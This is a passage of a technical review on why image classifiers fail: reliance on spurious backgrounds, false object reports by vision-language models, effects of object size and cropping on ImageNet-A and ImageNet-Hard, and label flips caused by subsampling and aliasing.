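For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made the network predict the background's class. That is the worst result over a large collection, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical new background. The paper also reports that one insect background changed the label to "insect" for 52% of the other objects, but this was the most effective insect background.

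The researchers also conclude that about 35% of the photographs need their background to be classified correctly. They counted photographs that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background. Some of these objects might be recognisable with no background at all, because the random background may have misled the network or the pasting may have damaged the picture.

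The log-odds formula predicts that the background term disappears if backgrounds are unrelated to the class during training. Consistent with this, a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. This training raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs.

More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they were less affected by misleading backgrounds. Their recognition of objects had improved faster than their use of backgrounds. A more recent paper, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), reports that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and background grows. It uses cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds as controls.

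### Spurious cues across ImageNet

Swapping backgrounds measures their average effect but doesn't identify the cues a classifier uses for each class. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) looked for these cues in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small distortions, whose features are easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 classes, the study selected the five features that contributed most, on average, to that class's logit. Online workers saw the five photographs that activated each feature most strongly, along with heatmaps, and judged whether the feature belonged to the object.

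The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and these affected 93 classes. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". These proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose the classes with the highest and lowest accuracies.

They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise, weak enough that a person could still recognise the picture, to the region that a feature highlighted. The network classified 95.4% of the selected photographs of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

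Water covers more of the picture than a duck's head, which could make the comparison unfair, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated the test with similar total amounts of noise. A more serious limitation is that, for each feature, they used only the 65 training photographs that activated it most strongly, out of about 1,300 in the class. The water was therefore unusually prominent, and the average drake photograph would probably show a smaller effect.

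A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), applied the noise test to other designs. Adding noise to one background feature of the loggerhead, a sea turtle, lowered accuracy by 74 points for ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP and 31 for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Models that use attention or learn from captions can therefore still rely on backgrounds.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted each class's photographs by the strength of their spurious cues and measured the gap in 89 models' accuracy between the photographs with the strongest and weakest cues. Across classes, the gaps of two models correlated at 0.69 on average, so the models tended to depend on cues in the same classes. This suggests that much of the dependence comes from the photographs rather than the design of the network. Adding a last layer trained on ImageNet to a fixed CLIP encoder also made CLIP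 less robust, which fits the fall in ImageNet-A scores when other encoders were given such a layer.

### Photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues that produce a label without the object. They started with the products u_k = w_ck × a_k, the amounts that each feature adds to the logit of class c. Principal component analysis finds the directions v_l in which these amounts vary most among the training photographs of the class. The logit then splits into

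z_c = constant + Σ_l α_l, where α_l = s_l × ⟨u − ū, v_l⟩

Here ū is the average of u over the class, s_l is the sum of the entries of v_l, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. If 15% of the hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, the features that respond to feeders rise and fall together, so one component can represent the feeder. This split corresponds to groups of photographs with something in common, whereas the earlier split by grid position corresponds to areas of the picture.

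To see what a component represented, the researchers altered a plain grey image to maximise the component's value. For "hummingbird", one of these images showed a feeder and no bird. A reviewer went through ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious cues in 233 classes remained.

The researchers then collected web photographs that showed the cue but not the object, and four ImageNet classifiers gave them the label of the missing object. For example, they labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of the available classes. Two classes can also share a cue, as fountains and fireboats share jets of water, and images of one can then be misclassified as the class with more photographs containing that cue. These examples show that the cue is enough to produce the label, but not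 how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for them.

The split also allows a repair without retraining, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It subtracts a spurious component from the logit whenever that component is positive, so a feeder no longer adds to the score for "hummingbird" but the bird itself still does. SpuFix made classifiers less dependent on the known cues and hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it can't correct for cues nobody has found.

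*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that needs only a classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier's score for the target class guides the next description. For a classifier trained on birds in artificially matched surroundings, the search found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Each step takes about 15 seconds, so a search of up to 1,000 steps can take more than four hours for one class.

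### Background errors in CLIP

CLIP learned from far more varied pictures than those in ImageNet, but its captions also describe objects in their usual surroundings. In a test that included 50 of the spurious visual cues from Neuhaus and colleagues, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to such cues than classifiers with an ordinary last layer. Larger CLIP models did better. CLIP was much worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and text in the picture.

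Wang and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimals to test CLIP on real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, one group in common surroundings and another in unusual ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original comparison was at least 5 points less accurate on the unusual group. But for two models, isolating the animals from their backgrounds barely changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 points. The animals in the two groups must therefore differ in other ways, such as pose or size.

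Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting the errors into object-driven and background-driven, as they did for ImageNet. Their method finds the regions behind a label by grouping similar patches of a picture, blocking CLIP's attention to one group at a time and measuring how far the match with the label falls. One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimals and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of background-driven errors was small and about the same in both groups (6.2% and 7.3%).

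For a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the generated images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for three. The generator may have altered the objects, a problem that Xiao and colleagues reduced by comparing two kinds of pasted picture.

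Only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures were background-driven, and confusion between similar classes remained the largest category. Backgrounds may have caused a larger share of the drop than this figure suggests, because the method mainly detects cues that trigger a wrong label. If CLIP calls a swan in a kitchen a goose, the error counts as confusion between similar classes because the evidence for "goose" lies on the bird. On a lake, the water might have added enough evidence for CLIP to choose "swan".

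When the researchers made the objects smaller, the background-driven share for this model rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, as one would expect if the object has to compete with its surroundings. They tested 18 CLIP-type models, and increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. ViT-bigG, one of the largest, still had a share of 32.7% for the smaller objects. Models that divide the picture into smaller patches usually did better. With the same training data, the share was 30.5% for patches 16 pixels wide and 50.7% for patches 32 pixels wide.

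### Objects that vision-language models report by mistake

Models that answer in free text can also report an object because its usual surroundings are present. *SpurLens* (2025) measured both false reports and missed objects in five such models. It used a language model to generate up to 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then compared how often a model recognised the object in the 50 photographs with the strongest cue and the 50 with the weakest.

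For the American alligator, the largest gap was 17.3 points for GPT-4o mini, with water as the cue, and 24.7 points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue. These figures are probably too high, because the largest of many gaps measured on small samples will partly reflect chance. The researchers measured false reports using the same cues in photographs of other classes.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested false reports more directly. The researchers asked whether an object was present in pictures that contained its usual context but not the object itself:

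| Pictures without the object | False "yes" before unlearning | False "yes" after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Object masked out | 61.2% | 12.3–21.4% |
| Object replaced with generated background | 64.8% | 15.8–22.5% |
| Photographs that contain only the cue | 56.0% | 14.9–19.8% |

In most of these cases, the context was enough for the original model to report the object. A mask can leave a recognisable outline, but that can't explain the 56% rate for photographs that never contained the object. The pictures were meant to be misleading, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. On another test with altered pictures, the three models in the study had hallucination rates of 7.4% to 12.9%. Two of them, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, date from 2025 or later, so recent models also have the problem.

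Unlearning trains the model further on two sets of examples. The model learns to keep its correct answers on one set, such as objects without their usual context, and to give up its answers on the other, such as contexts without the object. The table's ranges cover three ways of choosing these sets. All three reduced false reports substantially, but even the best left about one in eight.

### Cues that spread through the network

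A network mixes evidence from the object and the background as it processes a picture, though the log-odds account treats them as separate sources. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this mixing in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They ran each network on a picture and on a matched version without the cue. At a chosen layer, they replaced the values at the cue's location in the first run with those from the second, then let the network finish the run.

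If z is the original logit of the predicted class, z₀ its logit without the cue, and z_l its logit after a replacement at layer l, the score is

W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀)

A W of 1 means the replacement removes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means it removes none. Suppose the logit is 8 with water in the picture and 3 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the logit to 3.5, W is 0.9. If one at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, W is 0.1.

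In 86% to 93% of the cases, W eventually fell to a low level and stayed there, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in. They kept only cases where removing the cue from the picture, such as the water in the photograph, clearly lowered the logit. Their subtitle describes classifiers that keep using cues after removal, but this happens only when the cue is replaced inside the network, after its effect has spread to other positions.

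In one of the two main datasets, the cue was the entire background behind a bird. When the values at all positions outside the bird were replaced late in ResNet-50, the original values on the bird were enough to preserve most of the background's effect. A heatmap that highlights the bird therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the background, and ignoring the background positions in the last grid wouldn't remove the background's influence. Both datasets have strong artificial links between class and background, so the effect may be weaker in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs.

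### Context in human vision

People use context too, and it would be unreasonable to expect a classifier to ignore it. Xiao and colleagues note that people may need the background when an object is blurred or distorted. Neuhaus and colleagues also accept that a classifier may draw confidence from context, and call a cue harmful only if it produces the label when the object is absent.

The log-odds formula shows why context can be both useful and harmless. In the example with shovels and dogs, the objects were so unclear that the snow outweighed them. If their appearance pointed to the right class 99% of the time, the object term would be 4.60, and the 2.48 from the snow could not change the label. A person who clearly sees a dog can therefore use the snow as evidence and still call it a dog. The classifiers err when the background determines the label even though the object is clear, or when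 they report an object that isn't there.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise most ImageNet objects without help from the background. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on testing people with the same background-swapped pictures.

Removing a model's reliance on context can make some of its correct answers wrong. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* compared one model's answers to 2,400 questions before and after unlearning. Unlearning corrected 464 wrong answers and made 18 right ones wrong, although another table in the paper implies a smaller improvement. Across this and two other tests, the newly wrong answers mainly concerned objects that were small, distant, partly hidden or ambiguous, which a person would probably also have used context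 to identify.

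## Separating the effect of background from object size and framing

When an object is small, the background usually fills most of the picture. If a classifier gets such a picture wrong, the background may have caused the error, or the object may have covered too few pixels. In the example of the dog in the snow, the label changed when the dog covered one more position.

ImageNet-A contains many small objects, partly because its filter selects for them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a ResNet-50 to apply a similar filter to the 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs of the same 200 classes. In the correctly labelled photographs that passed, the object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all photographs of these classes. The median was between 17% and 24% with each of seven other networks as the filter, including CLIP and DINOv2, so small objects aren't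 difficult only for ResNet-50.

### Hand-cropped photographs

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of the failures on ImageNet-A. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 random photographs with ResNeXt50, a relative of ResNet-50 that classified only 6% of them correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. The network classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as a "park bench" with 73% confidence, and the heatmap highlighted the bridge. The researchers judged the overlap by eye, and a heatmap can only suggest the cause of an error, so they next removed the backgrounds.

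Ten volunteers drew a rectangle around the object in each photograph. They discarded 127 photographs that showed several kinds of object or that they couldn't recognise even with the label. The other 7,373 crops form ImageNet-A-Crop, on which every network did better:

| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A-Crop |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
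| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp (extra training on deliberately distorted pictures) | 44.73% | 59.63% |

ResNet-50 starts at zero on ImageNet-A because of the filtering, so no change to the input can lower its score, and even a harmful one may raise it. Taesiri and colleagues zoomed out of each picture in many ways and took the most confident answer. This lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 75.75% to 69.06%, but raised it on ImageNet-A from 0.21% to 2.79%. Filtering can thus make a harmful change look like an improvement of 2 or 3 points, but it is unlikely to account for a gain of 25 points.

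ResNeXt101 is a better test because it was not used in the filtering. Cropping raised its score by 29 points, more than ResNet-50's, and reduced its errors by about 31%, but it still misclassified nearly two-thirds of the photographs. ResNeXt101 is closely related to ResNet-50 and makes many of the same errors, so some selection effect may remain.

### Removing the background without enlarging the object

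Cropping removes background, but resizing each crop to the network's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues first scaled the whole photograph to 224 pixels and measured the object in it. They then fed the crop to ResNet-50 at the next size up from the object's, choosing from 14, 28, 56, 112 or 224 pixels. For example, an object of 107 by 73 pixels went in at 112 by 112. They also tried twice the chosen size.

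| Longer side of the object in the scaled photograph | Photographs | Accuracy at about the same size | Accuracy at twice that input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113–224 pixels | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 57–112 pixels | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 29–56 pixels | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 15–28 pixels | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 14 pixels or less | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

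ResNet-50 scored 16.94% with the background removed and the object at roughly its original size. Enlarging every crop to 224 pixels raised this to 25.17%. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the first 17 points mainly to the background and the other 8 mainly to object size.

This split is approximate. An object could still grow by up to a factor of two to reach the next size on the list, so some of the 17 points may be due to size. However, ResNet-50 was trained on much larger inputs, and a 28-pixel crop leaves only one position in its last grid. Such a small input may reduce accuracy and hide part of the benefit of removing the background.

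The order of the changes also matters. Li and colleagues enlarged whole photographs to 800 by 600 pixels, after training the networks further at that size. ResNet-50 reached only 3.91%, and ResNeXt101 rose from 5.85% to 7.43%. Enlarging the object seems to help much more once the background is gone. Based on the logit formula, this may be because the object in an enlarged photograph still covers the same share of the grid, so the evidence from the background keeps its weight. If the two effects do depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the 25 points between them.

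Pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds makes it easier to test each factor separately. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) placed every object in the centre with its longer side at 134 pixels and changed only the background. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, while no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Li also used these classifiers to find the hardest way to assign eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy with that assignment and 50.3% with random ones. Backgrounds therefore matter even when size and position are fixed, but the effect depends heavily on the object. *ForAug* (2025) instead changed only the size of the pasted object. Training on recombined objects and backgrounds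 made networks more robust to changes in size, especially for small objects.

### Detection before classification

The volunteers knew which object to crop, but a practical system has to find it. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 110,664 ImageNet photographs with boxes, and used the label of its most confident box as the answer. The version built on ResNeXt101 scored 22.31% on ImageNet-A. This gave a little over half of the improvement from hand-cropping, although the detector also used larger input images and had learned from the boxes. The same approach reached 53.95% with EfficientNet-B7 and AdvProp.

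*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) used a newer detector, OWLv2, which can propose boxes without being given a list of classes. It gives each box an objectness score, which is high if the box seems to contain a complete object. An ordinary classifier then labels the crop from each box, and the system picks the crop with the highest product of objectness and classifier confidence. The paper tested this method with an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt and with SigLIP 2. One of the test sets was ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms.

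| Model and test set | Whole picture | Object crop | Crop and whole picture combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.38% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 29.99% | 25.64% |
| ConvNeXt, ObjectNet | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.86% |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet-A | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| SigLIP 2, ObjectNet | 60.68% | 59.44% | 64.00% |

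The ImageNet-A scores are lower than others reported for SigLIP 2, partly because the models had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 200.

The last column uses the whole picture's label unless the crop's confidence times its objectness is higher than the whole picture's confidence times the best objectness score in the picture. Suppose the best box has an objectness of 0.5 and the classifier labels it "lynx" with 60% confidence, which gives 0.30. If the classifier labels the whole picture "park bench" with 73% confidence, the product is 0.365 and the wrong label is used. Confident errors caused by the background can therefore remain, which may be why ConvNeXt did better on ImageNet-A with the crop alone.

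### Failures that remain after cropping

To study the remaining failures, Li and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They left out photographs in which the object was extremely small for its class and those whose crop ResNet-50 recognised. They then cropped each of the others so that the object filled about the same share of the picture as in an average ImageNet photograph of its class, which is 12% for volleyballs and 68% for red foxes. The set has 3,286 photographs, and ResNet-50 scores zero on it, again by design.

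The best network, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.57% on the cropped photographs and 35.48% on the uncropped versions. Four people studied three training photographs of each class, and the two who passed a qualifying test classified 600 pictures from the set. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%, so the pictures were difficult for people too, but much less so than for the networks. At least one of the two was right on 92% of the pictures.

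The remaining errors resemble those in the original catalogue, apart from the background cues. ResNet-50 labelled a red fox as "flamingo" and a chameleon as "lynx", possibly because of their unusual shapes. It also labelled a monarch butterfly under gauze as "apron", which suggests reliance on texture.

Newer models have overcome most of these failures. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, missing about 555 of the 7,500 photographs. Even if all 555 were among the 3,286 in ImageNet-A-Plus, the model would have classified 83% of those 3,286 correctly without cropping.

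### The best of 324 crops

Framing covers both the scale of a crop and its position. Taesiri and colleagues resized each photograph to 36 scales, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each scale they cut a 224-pixel square around each of nine points in a 3 by 3 grid and filled any area outside the photograph with black. This gave 324 crops per photograph, and they counted a photograph as correct if the network classified at least one crop correctly.

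| ImageNet-A | Standard crop | Any of 36 selected crops | Any of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| CLIP | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Independent random guesses | 0.5% | 16.5% | 80.3% |

These scores are upper bounds, and the one for 324 crops is very lenient. A random guess among 200 classes is wrong with probability 199/200, so the chance that at least one of 324 independent guesses is right is

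1 − (199/200)^324 ≈ 0.80

Taesiri and colleagues give an even higher random baseline of 100%, which would be correct for a guesser who never repeats a label. ResNet-50's 66.68% is below both figures because its labels for overlapping crops often agree, so it tries far fewer different labels than a random guesser would. The score therefore can't show how often ResNet-50 recognised a well-framed object. The result for 36 crops is more informative because it is far above the 16.5% expected from guessing, but the researchers selected those crops by checking which ones produced correct answers.

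The results for mislabelled pictures show how lenient this test is. Guo applied the same 324 crops to ImageNet validation pictures that ResNet-50 had misclassified in the standard view. At least one crop produced the listed label for 90.0% of the correctly labelled pictures, but also for 78.3% of the mislabelled ones. Crops of the mislabelled pictures may have shown something similar to the listed object.

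In practice, the right crop isn't known in advance. When Taesiri and colleagues chose the class predicted with the highest confidence in any zoomed-in crop, ResNet-50 scored 16.11% on ImageNet-A and CLIP scored 76.57%. The same method lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Centre bias and CLIP's use of context

Off-centre objects seem to be a minor cause of failure on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues calculated the upper bound separately for each of the nine positions, allowing any scale. The centre was up to about 25 points better than other positions on ImageNet-A and 23 points better on ObjectNet, compared with roughly 1 to 5 points on the other test sets. Enlarging the photographs and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from almost zero to 14.58%. The typical problem is therefore a small object in the centre. Taesiri and colleagues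 attribute ObjectNet's centre bias to its long, narrow smartphone pictures.

With such a bias, a model can score higher on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A by focusing on the centre of the image, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. On ObjectNet, an ordinary centre crop improved ConvNeXt's score by 11.8 points, compared with the 13.6 points that Janouskova and colleagues gained with a detector. On ImageNet-A, the crop added only 3.4 points and the detector 19.6, so the detector had a much clearer benefit there.

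When Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on the centre of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet pictures, every ImageNet-trained network improved, but CLIP did best at the standard scale and got worse when the picture was zoomed in or out. They suggest that CLIP already concentrates on the relevant part of a picture and needs some surrounding context. SigLIP 2's results support the need for context, since it lost 5 points on ordinary ImageNet with tight crops but did best on all three test sets with the crop and the whole picture combined. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the loss may also occur because the detector sometimes crops the wrong thing and SigLIP 2 then lacks the context to recover. In either case, removing all of the background is a poor remedy for such models.

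### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues also used the 324 crops to build a test that better framing would not solve. They took photographs, sketches and other pictures from seven ImageNet-style collections and kept those that CLIP misclassified in every crop. Human reviewers then removed 2,280 pictures with doubtful labels, and the researchers dropped some overlapping classes, which left 10,980 pictures. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet's validation photographs, almost none of the correctly labelled ones that passed showed a small object, so the filter largely excludes small objects as a cause of the errors.

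The CLIP model used to filter ImageNet-Hard scored 1.86% on it in 2023, below AlexNet's 7.34%. This is the same selection effect as with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 scored 14.74% on ImageNet-Hard, and the best network, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.00%. In November 2026, Guo tested 103 publicly released classifiers, and the best scored 42.2%. The test did not include large models that answer in free text, so the best current systems may do better.

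Much of the remaining difficulty comes from wrong labels. Guo estimates that about 36% of the pictures are mislabelled, based on a human relabelling of the ImageNet part and one annotator's judgements of a sample from the rest. Adding corrected labels to the accepted answers raised the best score to 55.5%, which is probably too generous because the original wrong labels still counted as correct. On the ImageNet part, accepting only classes that were actually in the picture raised the best model's score just from 64.3% to 65.3%, because some answers previously marked correct were now marked wrong, offsetting most of the gain.

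ImageNet-A seems less affected by this problem. Guo's annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 photographs that could be judged, about the same as the 11.1% in ImageNet's validation set.

The wrong labels also make it hard to tell which errors remain in ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort EfficientNet-L2's mistakes by comparing the predicted and listed labels. It classified 60.6% of them as confusions between unrelated classes, such as a llama labelled "plectrum". GPT-3.5 was given only the label names, so a correct prediction could count as one of these errors if the listed label was wrong.

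## Predictions that change between neighbouring video frames

Hendrycks and colleagues described a swimming alligator whose predicted label kept changing from frame to frame, although the animal looked much the same. An object's size and background hardly change between neighbouring frames, so neither can fully explain why the label changes.

A flip can have at least three causes. One is that the new frame contains less information, for example because the animal's head has gone under water or motion has blurred the image. People find such frames harder to classify too.

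The label may also change because two classes have nearly equal scores. If "alligator" has a logit of 2.50 and "cliff" 2.45, raising "cliff" by 0.1 changes the label to "cliff", although the probability of "alligator" falls only from 51% to 49% (counting just these two classes).

Finally, the network itself may respond unevenly to small movements. Its probability for the correct class can fall from very high to very low even though nothing important in the picture has changed. Azulay and Weiss (2018) show this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* with a video of an otter, in which a barely visible change of posture abruptly lowered a network's score for the correct class.

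### Subsampling and aliasing

Uneven responses are surprising in a convolutional network. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so if an object moves one pixel to the right, its pattern in the feature map does too. Averaging the map over all positions gives the same number wherever the object is, as long as it stays away from the edges. A network with only these steps would not change its predicted label when the object moved.

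ResNet-50 also subsamples, halving the grid five times and keeping only every second value each time. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the effect with a row of eight numbers. Max pooling of width 2 and stride 2 splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger number from each. When the row is shifted, the number that drops off one end reappears at the other.

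| | Input | After max pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifted by one | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The shift doubles the average, so if this were one of the feature maps that ResNet-50 averages at the end, its contribution to every logit would double.

Max pooling combines two operations. The first takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, which turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This new row still shifts when the input shifts. The second operation keeps every second value, so the result depends on whether it starts at the first position or the second.

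The row 0, 1, 1, 1, repeated, is the sum of three simpler patterns:

- a constant 0.75
- a slow wave: −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0
- a fast alternation: −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25

Keeping every second value turns the fast alternation into a constant, either −0.25 or 0.25. The slow wave still averages zero, so the overall average becomes 0.5 or 1. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fast for the sampling grid appears as a slower one. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. According to the sampling theorem, the sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to avoid it.

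Azulay and Weiss proved that a network can subsample and still give a stable average if the values it drops can be interpolated from the ones it keeps. Let r(x) be the response at position x, x_i the positions that remain, and B a function that fills in the gaps, so that r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i). Then

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K Σ_i r(x_i)

where K is the same for every x_i. The sum over the remaining positions is therefore proportional to the sum over all positions, which does not change when the object moves. The result extends to movements in which different parts of the picture shift by different amounts, as an animal's legs do, if each feature depends only on an area that moves as a whole.

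Without this condition, a network is guaranteed to give the same prediction only for shifts that are multiples of its total subsampling factor. ResNet-50's factor is 32 in each direction, so the guarantee covers only one in 1,024 possible shifts.

### One-pixel shifts and photographers' habits

Azulay and Weiss tested how often this matters by moving 1,000 random ImageNet validation photographs by one pixel and checking whether the predicted label changed. In one version, they took a random crop of each photograph and moved the crop window diagonally. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black square of the usual size and moved it within the square.

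| Network | Label changed, shifted crop | Label changed, small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | 19% |

A ResNet-50 from another software package did worse, with 14% and 29%. Nobody searched for a harmful shift, as an attacker would. Filling the black area with colours from the edge of the picture, or enlarging the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it, also often changed the prediction.

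In the test on a black background, the one-pixel shift changed the ResNet-50's probability for its leading class by an average of 8.6 percentage points across all photographs, including those whose label stayed the same, so near ties between classes can't explain all of the instability. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of early layers, the label changed in fewer than 5% of cases. The rate rose towards the later layers, as one would expect if repeated subsampling is the cause.

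Azulay and Weiss argue that random cropping during training teaches the networks to ignore position only for pictures like those in the training set, where photographers' habits limit the variety. Nearly all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit all of them without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

To test this, the researchers measured how closely the features of each photograph matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even though this test used ordinary crops. Some of that difference probably comes from near ties between labels, since networks are less confident about unusual pictures. In a separate analysis, however,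 similarity to the training photographs predicted flips better than confidence did. One would expect many flips on the photographs in ImageNet-A, with their small objects.

### Blurring before subsampling

The usual remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes fast patterns. Zhang placed a blur between the two operations of max pooling. A blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 completely removes the fast alternation from the row 0, 1, 1, 1. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after the shift. The rows still differ, but both average 0.75. The same change works for other layers that skip positions.

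Zhang measured how often a network gave two randomly shifted versions of a photograph the same label. The blur raised this rate for ResNet-50 by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, with stronger blurs helping more. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because blurring discards detail. It reduced the share of consecutive frames with different labels from 7.9% to 6.9% on short artificial clips, in which a photograph gradually changes through noise, blur, rotation and similar effects.

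These gains are useful but small, perhaps partly because Zhang left ResNet-50's first subsampling step unblurred to save computation. Blurring made a much larger difference on CIFAR-10 when the network had not seen shifted images in training. The strongest blur raised agreement between the network's predictions for shifted versions of the same image from 88.1% to 98.1%.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on small pictures surrounded by black, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the step that replaces negative values with zero, which can create new fast patterns after the blur has removed the old ones. The following example, adapted from theirs, moves a single spike by one position. The last step subtracts 5 and then replaces negative values with zero.

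| Step | Spike in the middle | Spike one position to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Subtract 5, replace negatives with zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Both rows add up to 8 before the last step. After it, one adds up to 0 and the other to 1, so the feature is lost in one position but not in the other.

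*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that blurred pooling is not exactly shift-equivariant, even in theory, and proposes a pooling method that is. But a better filter alone can't solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss constructed a similar failure even with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit.

A network with no subsampling was perfectly stable under shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an otherwise similar network with subsampling. Removing subsampling from ResNet-50 would leave 50,176 positions in the last grid instead of 49, which would require far too much computation for most uses.

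### Two video datasets checked by people

Shifting a photograph isolates one change, but in a real video the object turns, the light changes and the camera shakes. To measure how such changes affect classifiers, Shankar, Dave and colleagues built two test sets from existing video collections in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They picked one random frame from each video, called the anchor, and took up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side.

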